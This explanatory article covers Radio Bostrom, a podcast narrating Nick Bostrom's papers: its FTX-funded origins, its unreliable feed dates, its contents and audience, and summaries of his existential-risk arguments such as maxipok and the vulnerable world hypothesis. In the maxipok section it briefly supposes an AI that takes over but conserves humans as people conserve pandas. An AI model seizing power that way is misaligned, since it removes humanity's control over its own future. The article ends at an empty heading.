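# Radio Bostrom: audio narrations of Nick Bostrom's papers

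## Who made Radio Bostrom, when and with what money

Radio Bostrom is a podcast of papers and essays by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, usually read aloud by hired human narrators. Peter Hartree and a small team launched it in August 2022 with a grant from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that collapsed three months later. Hartree later founded TYPE III AUDIO, a narration company that now hosts the podcast.

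Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher, born in 1973. When the podcast began, he was a professor at the University of Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute, according to Pablo and Leo's (2020) encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the online forum of the effective altruism movement. Recordings of his talks already existed, and the University of Oxford's *Nick Bostrom* podcast page has some from as early as 2008, but there was no audio of his written work.

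A few terms come up throughout that work. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all domains. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Effective altruism is a movement of researchers and donors who, as Gizmodo (2022) put it, apply scientific method and reasoning to charitable giving. A podcast feed is a public file in RSS format that podcast apps use to get a show's episodes, dates and running times.

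### The launch

On 8 August, Hartree announced in the EA Forum post *Radio Bostrom* (peterhartree, 2022) that four episodes were ready. They were *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on inventions that could devastate civilisation; *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, on what people might owe to minds that run on computers; *The Fable of the Dragon Tyrant*, an allegory about ageing and death; and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

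The plan was to have people narrate about 20 of Bostrom's most important papers, and more if possible. Hartree expected to have at least 15 finished by late August or early September. The recordings would be released as a podcast, on YouTube and on Bostrom's website. The team would pick five to ten of them for an introductory series, which Hartree hoped would become one of the best places to start with Bostrom. He also raised the idea of "perhaps, one day" adding critical discussions of the papers with invited guests, but the feed contains none.

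In the post, Hartree said he wanted the podcast on the first page of Google results for Bostrom's name. He advertised for a freelancer to promote it, first for a day or two and then for one or two weeks, with a budget of £1,000 to £10,000. In a comment a week later, he described the people he had in mind for the introductory series: a young person at school or university who leaned towards effective altruism, a policy person in government, a technology entrepreneur, and a researcher working to make AI more capable.

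Hartree led the project. Shaun Acker and Perrin Walker narrated, and the team was about to hire a third narrator, a woman not named in the post. Katy Moore checked the recordings ("audio-proofing"), Conor Barnes helped with web development, and Chloé Kalonek designed the visual identity. Matthew van der Merwe and Fin Moorhouse were advisers.

Bostrom had given permission for the recordings but had no formal affiliation with the project. Hartree added that he had heard Bostrom and his team were enthusiastic. Bostrom still had informal ties to the project. Van der Merwe co-wrote two of the texts in the Radio Bostrom feed with him, and the plan to put the audio on Bostrom's website made the podcast useful to him from the start. Radio Bostrom is best understood as a promotional project by admirers.

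In the comments under *Radio Bostrom*, a reader who liked much of Bostrom's work asked why Hartree had chosen to promote him in particular. The commenter wrote that critics were already using that work in "hit pieces" against effective altruism, especially *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper on the value lost when humanity is slow to develop advanced technology and settle space. The commenter worried that with a bigger audience, more people might hear something they disliked and hold it against the movement. Hartree replied to a suggestion about which papers to include and posted a draft running order for the introductory series, but he did not reply to this objection in the thread.

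The worry has some force, because Hartree was aiming at newcomers, and a newcomer who dislikes a first episode may never try a second. But the papers were already free to read online, and a full narration restores the context that a hostile quotation leaves out. That context matters especially for *Astronomical Waste*, which the team put in the introductory series. Bostrom concludes in it that utilitarians should care about the safety of technological development more than its speed, although the title suggests a case for haste.

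### The dates in the feed

The feed's release dates for the podcast's first 27 episodes cannot all be right. They run one a day from 1 to 27 August 2022, which would mean eight episodes were out by 8 August, but Hartree counted four that afternoon.

Other details support this. All 27 dates have a time of exactly midnight, whereas two short items from 2024 have times down to the second, as one would expect if software recorded the moment of release. The older episodes also have identification numbers from Buzzsprout, a podcast hosting service. If those numbers rise with each upload, which seems likely, the team uploaded the second episode before the first and the sixth before the fifth.

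The introductory series has its own feed, Radio Bostrom's *An Introduction to Nick Bostrom*, where the episodes are dated an hour apart on a single day, 25 August. One recording, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, appears in both feeds. Its date in the introductory feed is a day earlier than in the main one, although its Buzzsprout number there is higher. Somebody evidently set the dates by hand, probably to keep the episodes in the order the team wanted, because podcast apps sort them by date.

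Apple's listing for Radio Bostrom has the same dates, but podcast apps copy dates from the feed, so the listing doesn't independently confirm them. The audio files don't confirm them either. In the feed, the file addresses for the 27 episodes dated August 2022 all include a creation time of 6 November 2023, which is probably when the recordings moved to TYPE III AUDIO's servers.

Forum posts give more reliable dates. Four episodes existed by 8 August, and the team announced the introductory series in *An Audio Introduction to Nick Bostrom* on 29 August. That series reuses recordings from across the main feed, including some dated as late as 26 August. The month is therefore roughly right for much of the catalogue, but the exact days are unreliable.

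### The money

In the launch post, Hartree credited a grant from the "FTX Future Fund Regranting Program". FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main funder of the Future Fund. The fund opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year.

One of the fund's experiments was regranting, in which it gave discretionary budgets to independent part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, who looked for projects themselves. leopold and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, gave the reason: "Large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities." The first cohort had 21 regrantors. Each budget would typically range from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to be spent within about six months. A small podcast with no institution behind it suited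 this kind of funding, since a regrantor who knew Hartree or liked the idea could back it without waiting for a large foundation to notice it.

The regrantor's identity and the size of the grant are unknown. Hartree gave no figure at the launch. The fund published many of its regrants, and Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) announced a public page for them in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. But a copy of the fund's published grants from 27 July 2022, less than two weeks before the launch, has no entry for Radio Bostrom or Hartree. The regrant may have come too late for that list, or the fund may have left it off for another reason.

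The same list includes comparable projects. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel received $76,000 for an assistant, equipment and travel, and Lawrence Newport received $95,000 to launch a YouTube channel and run it for a year. Radio Bostrom needed only narrators, checking and a website, with no travel or original research. Its costs could well have been lower, though this is a guess based on the kind of work involved.

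Hartree had also received $60,000 from another source for independent study and a few "special projects", according to the grant report *Long-Term Future Fund* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. The report dates that round of payments to the second half of 2021, well before the podcast. On 19 August 2022, somebody commented under the report with a link to the Radio Bostrom launch post. The comment hints at a connection between the grant and the podcast but does not establish one, and Hartree mentioned only the FTX grant in the launch post.

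The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022 over possible "deception or dishonesty" at FTX (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues signed the resignation post. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

By June the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). After the collapse, some researchers never received promised money, while others tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to. It is unclear whether Hartree's team had received its full grant by then, or later returned any of it. The timing was better for Radio Bostrom than for many grantees, since the team had finished much of its recording before FTX failed.

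### From pilot to company

The project continued as a business, TYPE III AUDIO, after its funder shut down. On its *About us* page, the company credits Hartree, Walker and Moore with creating Radio Bostrom in the summer of 2022 and says readers can think of it as a "pilot" for TYPE III AUDIO. Hartree stayed on as founder and chief executive, Walker as senior narrator, and Moore as a part-time contractor in quality assurance. Moorhouse remained an informal adviser.

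The company went on to offer other writers much the same service that the team had provided for Bostrom, so the word "pilot" fits. In an early notice, TYPE III AUDIO promised more than 500 hours of human narration in its first year, for readers interested in effective altruism and in longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Its first clients were the EA Forum, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and AI. It was also recording a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It offered to edit podcasters' raw recordings and run their feeds.

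The same notice promised thousands of hours of AI narration, with people editing the scripts where a text needed it, for example to describe a graph. Radio Bostrom's selling point had been high-quality human reading. Cost explains much of the change. Narrating every EA Forum post by machine would cost about as much as a few professional human narrations a week, and the audio could be ready in the first days after publication, when most people read a post. Bostrom's papers suited human narrators better because there were a few dozen at most, many were years old, and nobody needed the audio right away.

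The Bostrom recordings moved into the catalogue of the new company, TYPE III AUDIO. When it opened an early test version of its website in May 2023, the playlists included *An Introduction to Nick Bostrom* (2023). In late August 2026 Radio Bostrom was still on the company's front page, which was by then mostly about AI. The page also had new narrations, some of them only days old, of LessWrong posts, essays from the AI safety group Redwood Research, and *ChinAI*, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on AI in China.

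## What the podcast contains and how many people it reached

In June 2026 the Radio Bostrom feed had 29 entries. Twenty-seven are full recordings dated August 2022, which together last 26 hours and 53 minutes. The other two are short items from 2024. The team went well past its target of about 20 papers.

The texts include academic papers, a fable, a letter from an imagined future, a long list of questions and answers, a magazine essay and a talk. The years in the table below come from the episode titles, except for *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, which came out in 2014 but has no year in its episode title.

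| Subject | Title | Year | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and the long-term future | *What is a Singleton?* | 2005 | 14 min |
| | *Astronomical Waste* | 2003 | 20 min |
| | *How Vulnerable is the World?* | 2021 | 23 min |
| | *Where Are They?* | 2008 | 33 min |
| | *The Unilateralist's Curse* | 2016 | 42 min |
| | *The Future of Human Evolution* | 2004 | 1 h 3 min |
| | *Technological Revolutions* | 2006 | 1 h 24 min |
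| | *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* | 2012 | 1 h 32 min |
| | *Information Hazards* | 2011 | 1 h 48 min |
| | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* | 2019 | 2 h 30 min |
| AI and digital minds | *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* | 2011 | 1 h |
| | *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* | 2020 | 1 h |
| | *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* | 2022 | 1 h 12 min |
| Human enhancement, ageing and utopia | *Letter from Utopia* (French) | 2008 | 19 min |
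| | *Letter from Utopia* | 2008 | 20 min |
| | *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* | 2005 | 35 min |
| | *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* | 2014 | 41 min |
| | *The Fable of the Dragon Tyrant* | 2005 | 44 min |
| | *Human Enhancement Ethics* | 2008 | 55 min |
| | *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* | 2021 | 1 h 10 min |
| | *The Reversal Test* | 2006 | 1 h 16 min |
| | *The Transhumanist FAQ* | 2003 | 3 h 2 min |
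| Philosophy and method | *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* | 1999 | 12 min |
| | *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* | 2014 | 35 min |
| | *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* | 2003 | 38 min |
| | *Base Camp for Mount Ethics* | 2022 | 59 min |
| | *Predictions from Philosophy?* | 1997 | 1 h 43 min |

The four longest recordings take up a third of the total time. Fifteen of the 27 recordings are of texts from before 2010. Recordings on risk and the long-term future last about ten and a half hours in total, those on human enhancement about nine, and those mainly about AI a little over three. Three recordings each have a chapter on superintelligence, and these chapters total 37 minutes. The longest, at just under 15 minutes, is from the 1997 text.

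*The Transhumanist FAQ* runs for three hours, 11% of the podcast's running time. On his homepage, Bostrom writes that about a hundred people worked on it with him and that it "feels like from another era." The episode description lists only his name and includes no such warning, so a listener could easily take all of it as his present view.

The team recorded two of the newest texts while they were still drafts, using version 0.9 of *Base Camp for Mount Ethics* and version 1.10 of *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. Bostrom has since posted version 1.21 of *Propositions*, dated 2023, so quotations taken from the recording may not match the current text.

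### The odd items

The French *Letter from Utopia*, translated by Jill Drouillard, is the only recording that isn't in English. *How Vulnerable is the World?* is the only full recording that the team credits to an outside producer. Bostrom and van der Merwe wrote it for the online magazine *Aeon* as a short version of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and the audio service Curio narrated it. Aeon and Curio let the team reuse the audio. The essay's recording lasts 23 minutes, less than a sixth as long as the paper's.

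The two items from 2024 are listed like ordinary episodes in a podcast app but are closer to notices. The first, dated 18 March, is a 97-second announcement of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, due out nine days later. The second, dated 8 August, has the title of his paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* but lasts 81 seconds, about long enough to read out the abstract. Its file address includes the tag "ai_narration", and its description spells AI as "A-eye", presumably so that a synthetic voice would pronounce it correctly. The project, which began with hired narrators, thus added a machine-read item two years later.

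Podcast directories list different numbers of episodes. The total is 42 on podm8 because it lists many of the August 2022 recordings twice. Castbox lists 28, which doesn't include the August 2024 item. Neither total means that recordings are missing from the feed.

### Tables, figures and references

Twenty of the 27 recordings have a timestamped outline in the episode description. The other seven are all under 45 minutes. The outlines are useful for long or difficult papers. In the recording of the simulation argument, for instance, the section "The Core of the Simulation Argument" lasts only 65 seconds, and a listener who doesn't follow it can replay it from 15:53.

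The outlines also give some idea of how the narrators handled tables and figures. *Information Hazards* has a marker for a table that classifies the hazards, and the next heading comes two and a quarter minutes later. *The Reversal Test* has markers for two figures. The first takes up to 99 seconds, so the narrator evidently describes it or reads its caption.

The marker "(Text Resumes)" appears three times in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* and once in the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. It seems to show where the narrator returns to the main text after a table or box, which lets a listener skip ahead.

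The narrators did not read out the bibliographies. The "References" section lasts nine seconds in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and seven in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, enough for a sentence referring listeners to the paper. They may also have shortened some technical passages, since the section of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that sets out the formal model takes a minute and a half in a recording of almost 42 minutes. Listeners still need the written version to check a calculation or follow up a source.

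The descriptions link to those written versions, though at least one link is wrong. The description of *Human Enhancement Ethics* shows the correct address, but the link opens the paper on the simulation argument. The outlines also contain small errors, such as a stray "Marker 17" among the headings of *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*.

### What is missing

The largest gap is *Superintelligence* (2014), the bestseller that brought Bostrom's ideas about AI to a wide public. Hartree planned to cover papers, so the omission is understandable, but a newcomer looking for Bostrom's main work on AI will not find it here. The podcast also omits *Deep Utopia*, apart from the notice, although it has a commercial audiobook.

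Several well-known papers have no recording either. They include *Infinite Ethics*, on whether moral theories that add up value still work in an infinite universe, and *The Future of Humanity*, which Hartree had considered for the introductory series. The feed also lacks *Racing to the Precipice*, a game-theory model of developers who cut safety precautions to be first to build AI. Apart from the 12-minute primer on the doomsday argument, the feed has little of Bostrom's work on anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer.

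The podcast feed has nothing from 2025 or 2026. A March 2026 copy of Bostrom's homepage, in Longterm Wiki's *Nick Bostrom's Homepage*, lists recent additions that include a poem called *Sandcastles* and two working papers that are not in the feed, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) matters most to a listener because it complicates the message of *Astronomical Waste*. The older paper's case for putting safety ahead of speed depends on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, while the newer paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that these people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old,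 which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now rather than never raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how many years superintelligence is assumed to add. If it added only 20, the threshold would be one third.

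Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances, so waiting has a benefit as well as a drawback. In most cases the best delay is still less than ten years, but it is longer when the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so the new paper does not refute the old one. But listeners who know Bostrom only from the podcast would not learn that he has also argued for moving fairly quickly.

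On his homepage, Bostrom says that people who have read only part of his work sometimes take him for a "gung-ho transhumanist" or for someone opposed to AI. He explains that many of his papers look at one side of a question or explore what follows from one set of assumptions. The podcast also covers only part of his work, with nine hours on enhancement and nothing from the past two years, so it could give listeners the same mistaken impressions.

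### The introductory series

The team released *An Audio Introduction to Nick Bostrom* on 29 August 2022. It has 13 episodes and lasts just over ten hours. All but the first episode are also in the main feed. The first is a 12-minute introduction that includes a short biography and an abridged text in which Bostrom explains the purpose of his research. It ends with his answer to the website Edge.org, which asked thinkers in 2008 what they had changed their minds about.

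After that, the Radio Bostrom series runs as follows:

- *How Vulnerable is the World?*
- *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*
- *The Fable of the Dragon Tyrant*
- *Technological Revolutions*
- *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*
- *Astronomical Waste*
- *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*
- *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*
- *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*
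- *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*
- *Base Camp for Mount Ethics*
- *Letter from Utopia*

Two weeks before the release, Hartree posted a rather different draft under the launch post for Radio Bostrom. He listed the simulation argument among the texts that "didn't quite make the cut", together with *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, *What is a Singleton?* and the primer on the doomsday argument. The simulation argument and *Existential Risk Prevention* ended up in the series, the latter in third place.

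In the thread, Hartree did not explain the change. A forum user, Will Aldred, had included the simulation argument in a suggested list of 12 papers, but the final series has only one other paper from that list, *Astronomical Waste*. Leaving out the simulation argument would have been odd in any case, since it is one of Bostrom's best-known ideas and the narration is only 38 minutes long.

Other choices made the series harder for a beginner. The draft series included *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a general overview that Bostrom wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky for a handbook. In the final series, the only episode mainly about AI is *Propositions*, a draft made up of many specific claims, which is more recent but assumes more background knowledge. The third episode also jumps from a 23-minute magazine essay to a 92-minute academic paper. But the team dropped Hartree's idea of following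 the essay with the full two-and-a-half-hour paper on the same subject, which would have been a bigger jump.

The line-up seems to have changed at least once more. The podcast database Rephonic lists 14 episodes for the Radio Bostrom series, including *Human Enhancement Ethics* and an entry marked "Coming soon". Neither is in the current feed.

### Evidence of the audience

In March 2026, Apple Podcasts showed a score of 4.6 out of 5 for Radio Bostrom, from five ratings. One more rating of two stars would have lowered the average to about 4.2. Apple shows ratings separately for each country, so listeners elsewhere may have left others. The five ratings may also be biased, because Hartree's launch post asked readers to write five-star reviews and told them that the first few were "especially valuable".

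The launch post has a score of 77 on the EA Forum, and the announcement of the introductory series has 55. A copy of *An Audio Introduction to Nick Bostrom* on LessWrong has a score of 12 and no comments. These scores are totals of readers' votes, with votes from established members sometimes counting for more than one point. They measure how much forum readers liked an announcement, but readers could vote without playing an episode, and people who found the podcast through an app would probably never see the post.

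Some listeners may have come from links on other websites, though the links don't show how many. Bostrom's homepage has audio links next to at least 12 papers. All 12 are in the podcast feed, and Hartree had planned to add the recordings to the site, so the links very likely lead to the team's narrations. Pablo and Leo also link to the podcast from their EA Forum entry on Bostrom. Readers who follow these links are already interested in him, whereas Hartree had also hoped to reach newcomers.

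Radio Bostrom has no published download or subscriber counts. There is also no Spotify rating to compare with Apple's, and no view count for the YouTube channel that Hartree planned. Rephonic provides audience estimates for the series only to paying customers. The public figures are consistent with an audience of anywhere from a few hundred people to many thousands.

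## The recordings on existential risk

Three of the recordings build on one another and are easiest to follow in the order Bostrom wrote them. The first, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), concludes that safety matters more than speed in technological development. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he turns that conclusion into a rule for choosing what to do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what governments might have to do to protect civilization.

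### Why safety matters more than speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that any delay in settling space prevents worthwhile lives, because an advanced civilisation could support them with the energy that stars now give off unused. He estimates how many lives a delay would prevent in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He takes the supercluster to have about 10¹³ stars.

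Bostrom supposes that computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a computer could run a mind, he repeats the estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star and still finds a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

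Bostrom argues that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could hasten or delay settlement by decades at most. If the stars stay usable for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of what humanity could have had, which is the same expected loss as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom therefore holds that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He says standard utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

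An obvious objection is that people who never exist cannot miss anything. On a "person-affecting" view, people's duties are mainly to those who exist now or will come to exist, so extinction is bad only for the people it kills or whose lives it makes worse. Bostrom considers this view at the end of the paper, and it changes his conclusion. If nobody alive today will live to see space settled, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He considers that roughly as serious as poverty and disease, so preventing it is very important but not overriding.

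But he thinks it would be overconfident to give existing people less than about a 1% chance of living that long, since researchers might find a way to halt ageing. Those people could then gain enormously, provided the technology came before they died. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of catastrophe, as Bostrom later did in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

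According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use the phrase to mean the loss from never expanding into space, not the loss from delay.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by how they relate to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can fix. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

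Only the first class requires everyone to die. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) give two examples of catastrophes with survivors: a global totalitarian regime that never ends, and an AI that takes over but conserves humans much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

Bostrom's rule of thumb for avoiding all four is "maxipok", short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. He intends it for people acting for the general good, not as a guide to private life.

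### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth

To show how much is at stake, Bostrom imagines a modest future in which Earth holds a billion people at a time for another billion years, with no space settlement and no minds running on computers. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.

He then supposes that somebody reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which would raise a survival chance of 80% to 80.000001%. This is a change in probability of 10⁻⁸. Multiplying that by 10¹⁶ lives gives 100 million lives in expectation.

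The multiplication is correct, but David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls the result misleading. All 10¹⁶ people live only if humanity survives ten million centuries, each with its own risk. If that risk is *r* per century, the probability of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving all ten million, *r* must be about two in a million or less. Yet many researchers who worry about existential risk estimate it at 15% to 20% for this century alone. A change that sounds tiny could therefore mean making every century about 100,000 times safer than this one, and people alive now have little control over risks a million centuries away.

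If existential risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last about five centuries. With a billion lives per century, reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ in this century only is worth 10⁻⁸ × 5 billion, or 50 lives, while Bostrom's figure is two million times as large.

Thorstad adds that people saved from one danger remain exposed to all the others so, oddly, the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less they should value removing a single danger. He reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that reduces the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. In their most favourable case, the programme costs 12.5 cents per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme makes only the present century safer, the cost is $250, compared with roughly $100 for the best global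 health charities.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that humanity might reach a state with close to zero extinction risk, and that even a small chance of this restores most of the value. In the case above, if there is a 1% chance that the risk disappears after this century, the same reduction is worth 10⁻⁸ × 0.01 × 10¹⁶, or a million lives. That is a hundredth of Bostrom's figure and 20,000 times the pessimistic one.

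This reply seems correct but incomplete. Thorstad calls the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall for good the "time of perils" hypothesis, and he mostly sets it aside in the paper. Few people could claim to be 99% sure that it is false. But under this reply, almost all the value comes from one unlikely future, so people who distrust small chances of huge benefits have a reason to discount it.

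Bostrom's claim in *Astronomical Waste* that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years also assumes that civilisation becomes very safe and stays so. If the risk instead stays at 20% per century, cutting it by one percentage point this century raises the chance of surviving the century from 80% to 81%. A delay of less than six years cancels that gain, because humanity might die out during the delay.

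### When maxipok gives bad advice

MacAskill and Assadi accept that the far future matters enormously but still reject maxipok. In their main example, there is a 1% risk that terrorists will use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

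They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If an action changes these to *P*′ and *K*′, the total effect is:

(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*)

If *K* is 100, the first part, from lower risk, is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1. The second part, from a worse future, is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. The world government does more harm than good, but maxipok still recommends it because the rule includes only the first part.

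Maxipok would be safe to follow if the second part were always small. That would be true if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or extremely good, and nobody could steer towards anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. In support of it, Bostrom has suggested that many fairly good civilisations would move towards the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Rival groups might also divide up space and use their shares well or badly, so the future could end up anywhere between the two extremes. They want people to work on which values and institutions become permanent, as well as on preventing catastrophe.

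One commenter on the EA Forum summary, *Against Maxipok*, objected that its criticism was aimed at too strong a version of the rule. Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, so the commenter argued that one bad result does not refute it and that a critic needs to show that some other rule works better. The commenter also defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most permanent changes that predictably make the future worse might destroy more than 90% of its value, which would make them existential catastrophes that maxipok already covers. Another commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia could agree not to end the world far more easily than they could agree on which values to make permanent.

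Given these replies, maxipok can still serve as a default for actions that do little except reduce risk, such as tracking dangerous asteroids. The rule is least reliable when the protection is permanent and changes how everyone lives. Bostrom considers such protection in the longest of the three recordings.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck. It cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

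Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough to make one.

Szilard cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the US government closes physics departments, the expelled students wonder why, and some guess correctly. If it bans glass, pieces remain scattered everywhere. Eventually extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. Survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities may execute anyone caught with banned materials on the spot. Bostrom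 calls this the optimistic scenario; in the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

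- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

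Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than the one for existential catastrophe. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
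|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Vast numbers of people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

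Type 1 needs only a few people with very unusual motives, whereas ordinary motives are enough for types 2a and 2b. Bostrom illustrates type 0 with two real episodes. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test would yield six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom writes that humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation.

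### Surveillance and world governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe and expects little from two of them. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and if it worked, the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is more sensible, but it may only delay the danger.

Changing people's motives would not help much against type 1 either. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and in the worst cases a single attacker could cause the catastrophe.

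The first of the two remaining capacities, preventive policing, would let states stop almost any individual or small group before they act, which type 1 requires. The second, global governance, would stop states from using a technology destructively or refusing to do their share, which types 2a and 2b require. Some threats need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

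To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP.

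He also argues against waiting for a threat to appear, because the system would take years to build, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. States could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He barely discusses other drawbacks until late in the paper and doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh them.

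The short *Aeon* version, Bostrom and van der Merwe's *How vulnerable is the world?*, keeps the urn, "easy nukes" and the freedom tags, and it also gives no verdict. It describes three kinds of black ball instead of four, omitting type 0, and doesn't number them. It also omits the semi-anarchic default condition and the threshold for devastation, so a listener gets no exact statement of the hypothesis.

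Bostrom and van der Merwe also define a black ball as a technology that "invariably" destroys its inventors, omitting the paper's "or by default". Taken literally, that would make any defence pointless, though they go on to discuss some. They leave out the option of slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so the choice between stopping all research and policing everyone sounds starker than in the paper. They do add that the freedom tag's Orwellian name is deliberate. The essay is a good introduction, but anyone who wants to criticise the argument needs the full recording.

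### Objections to the surveillance argument

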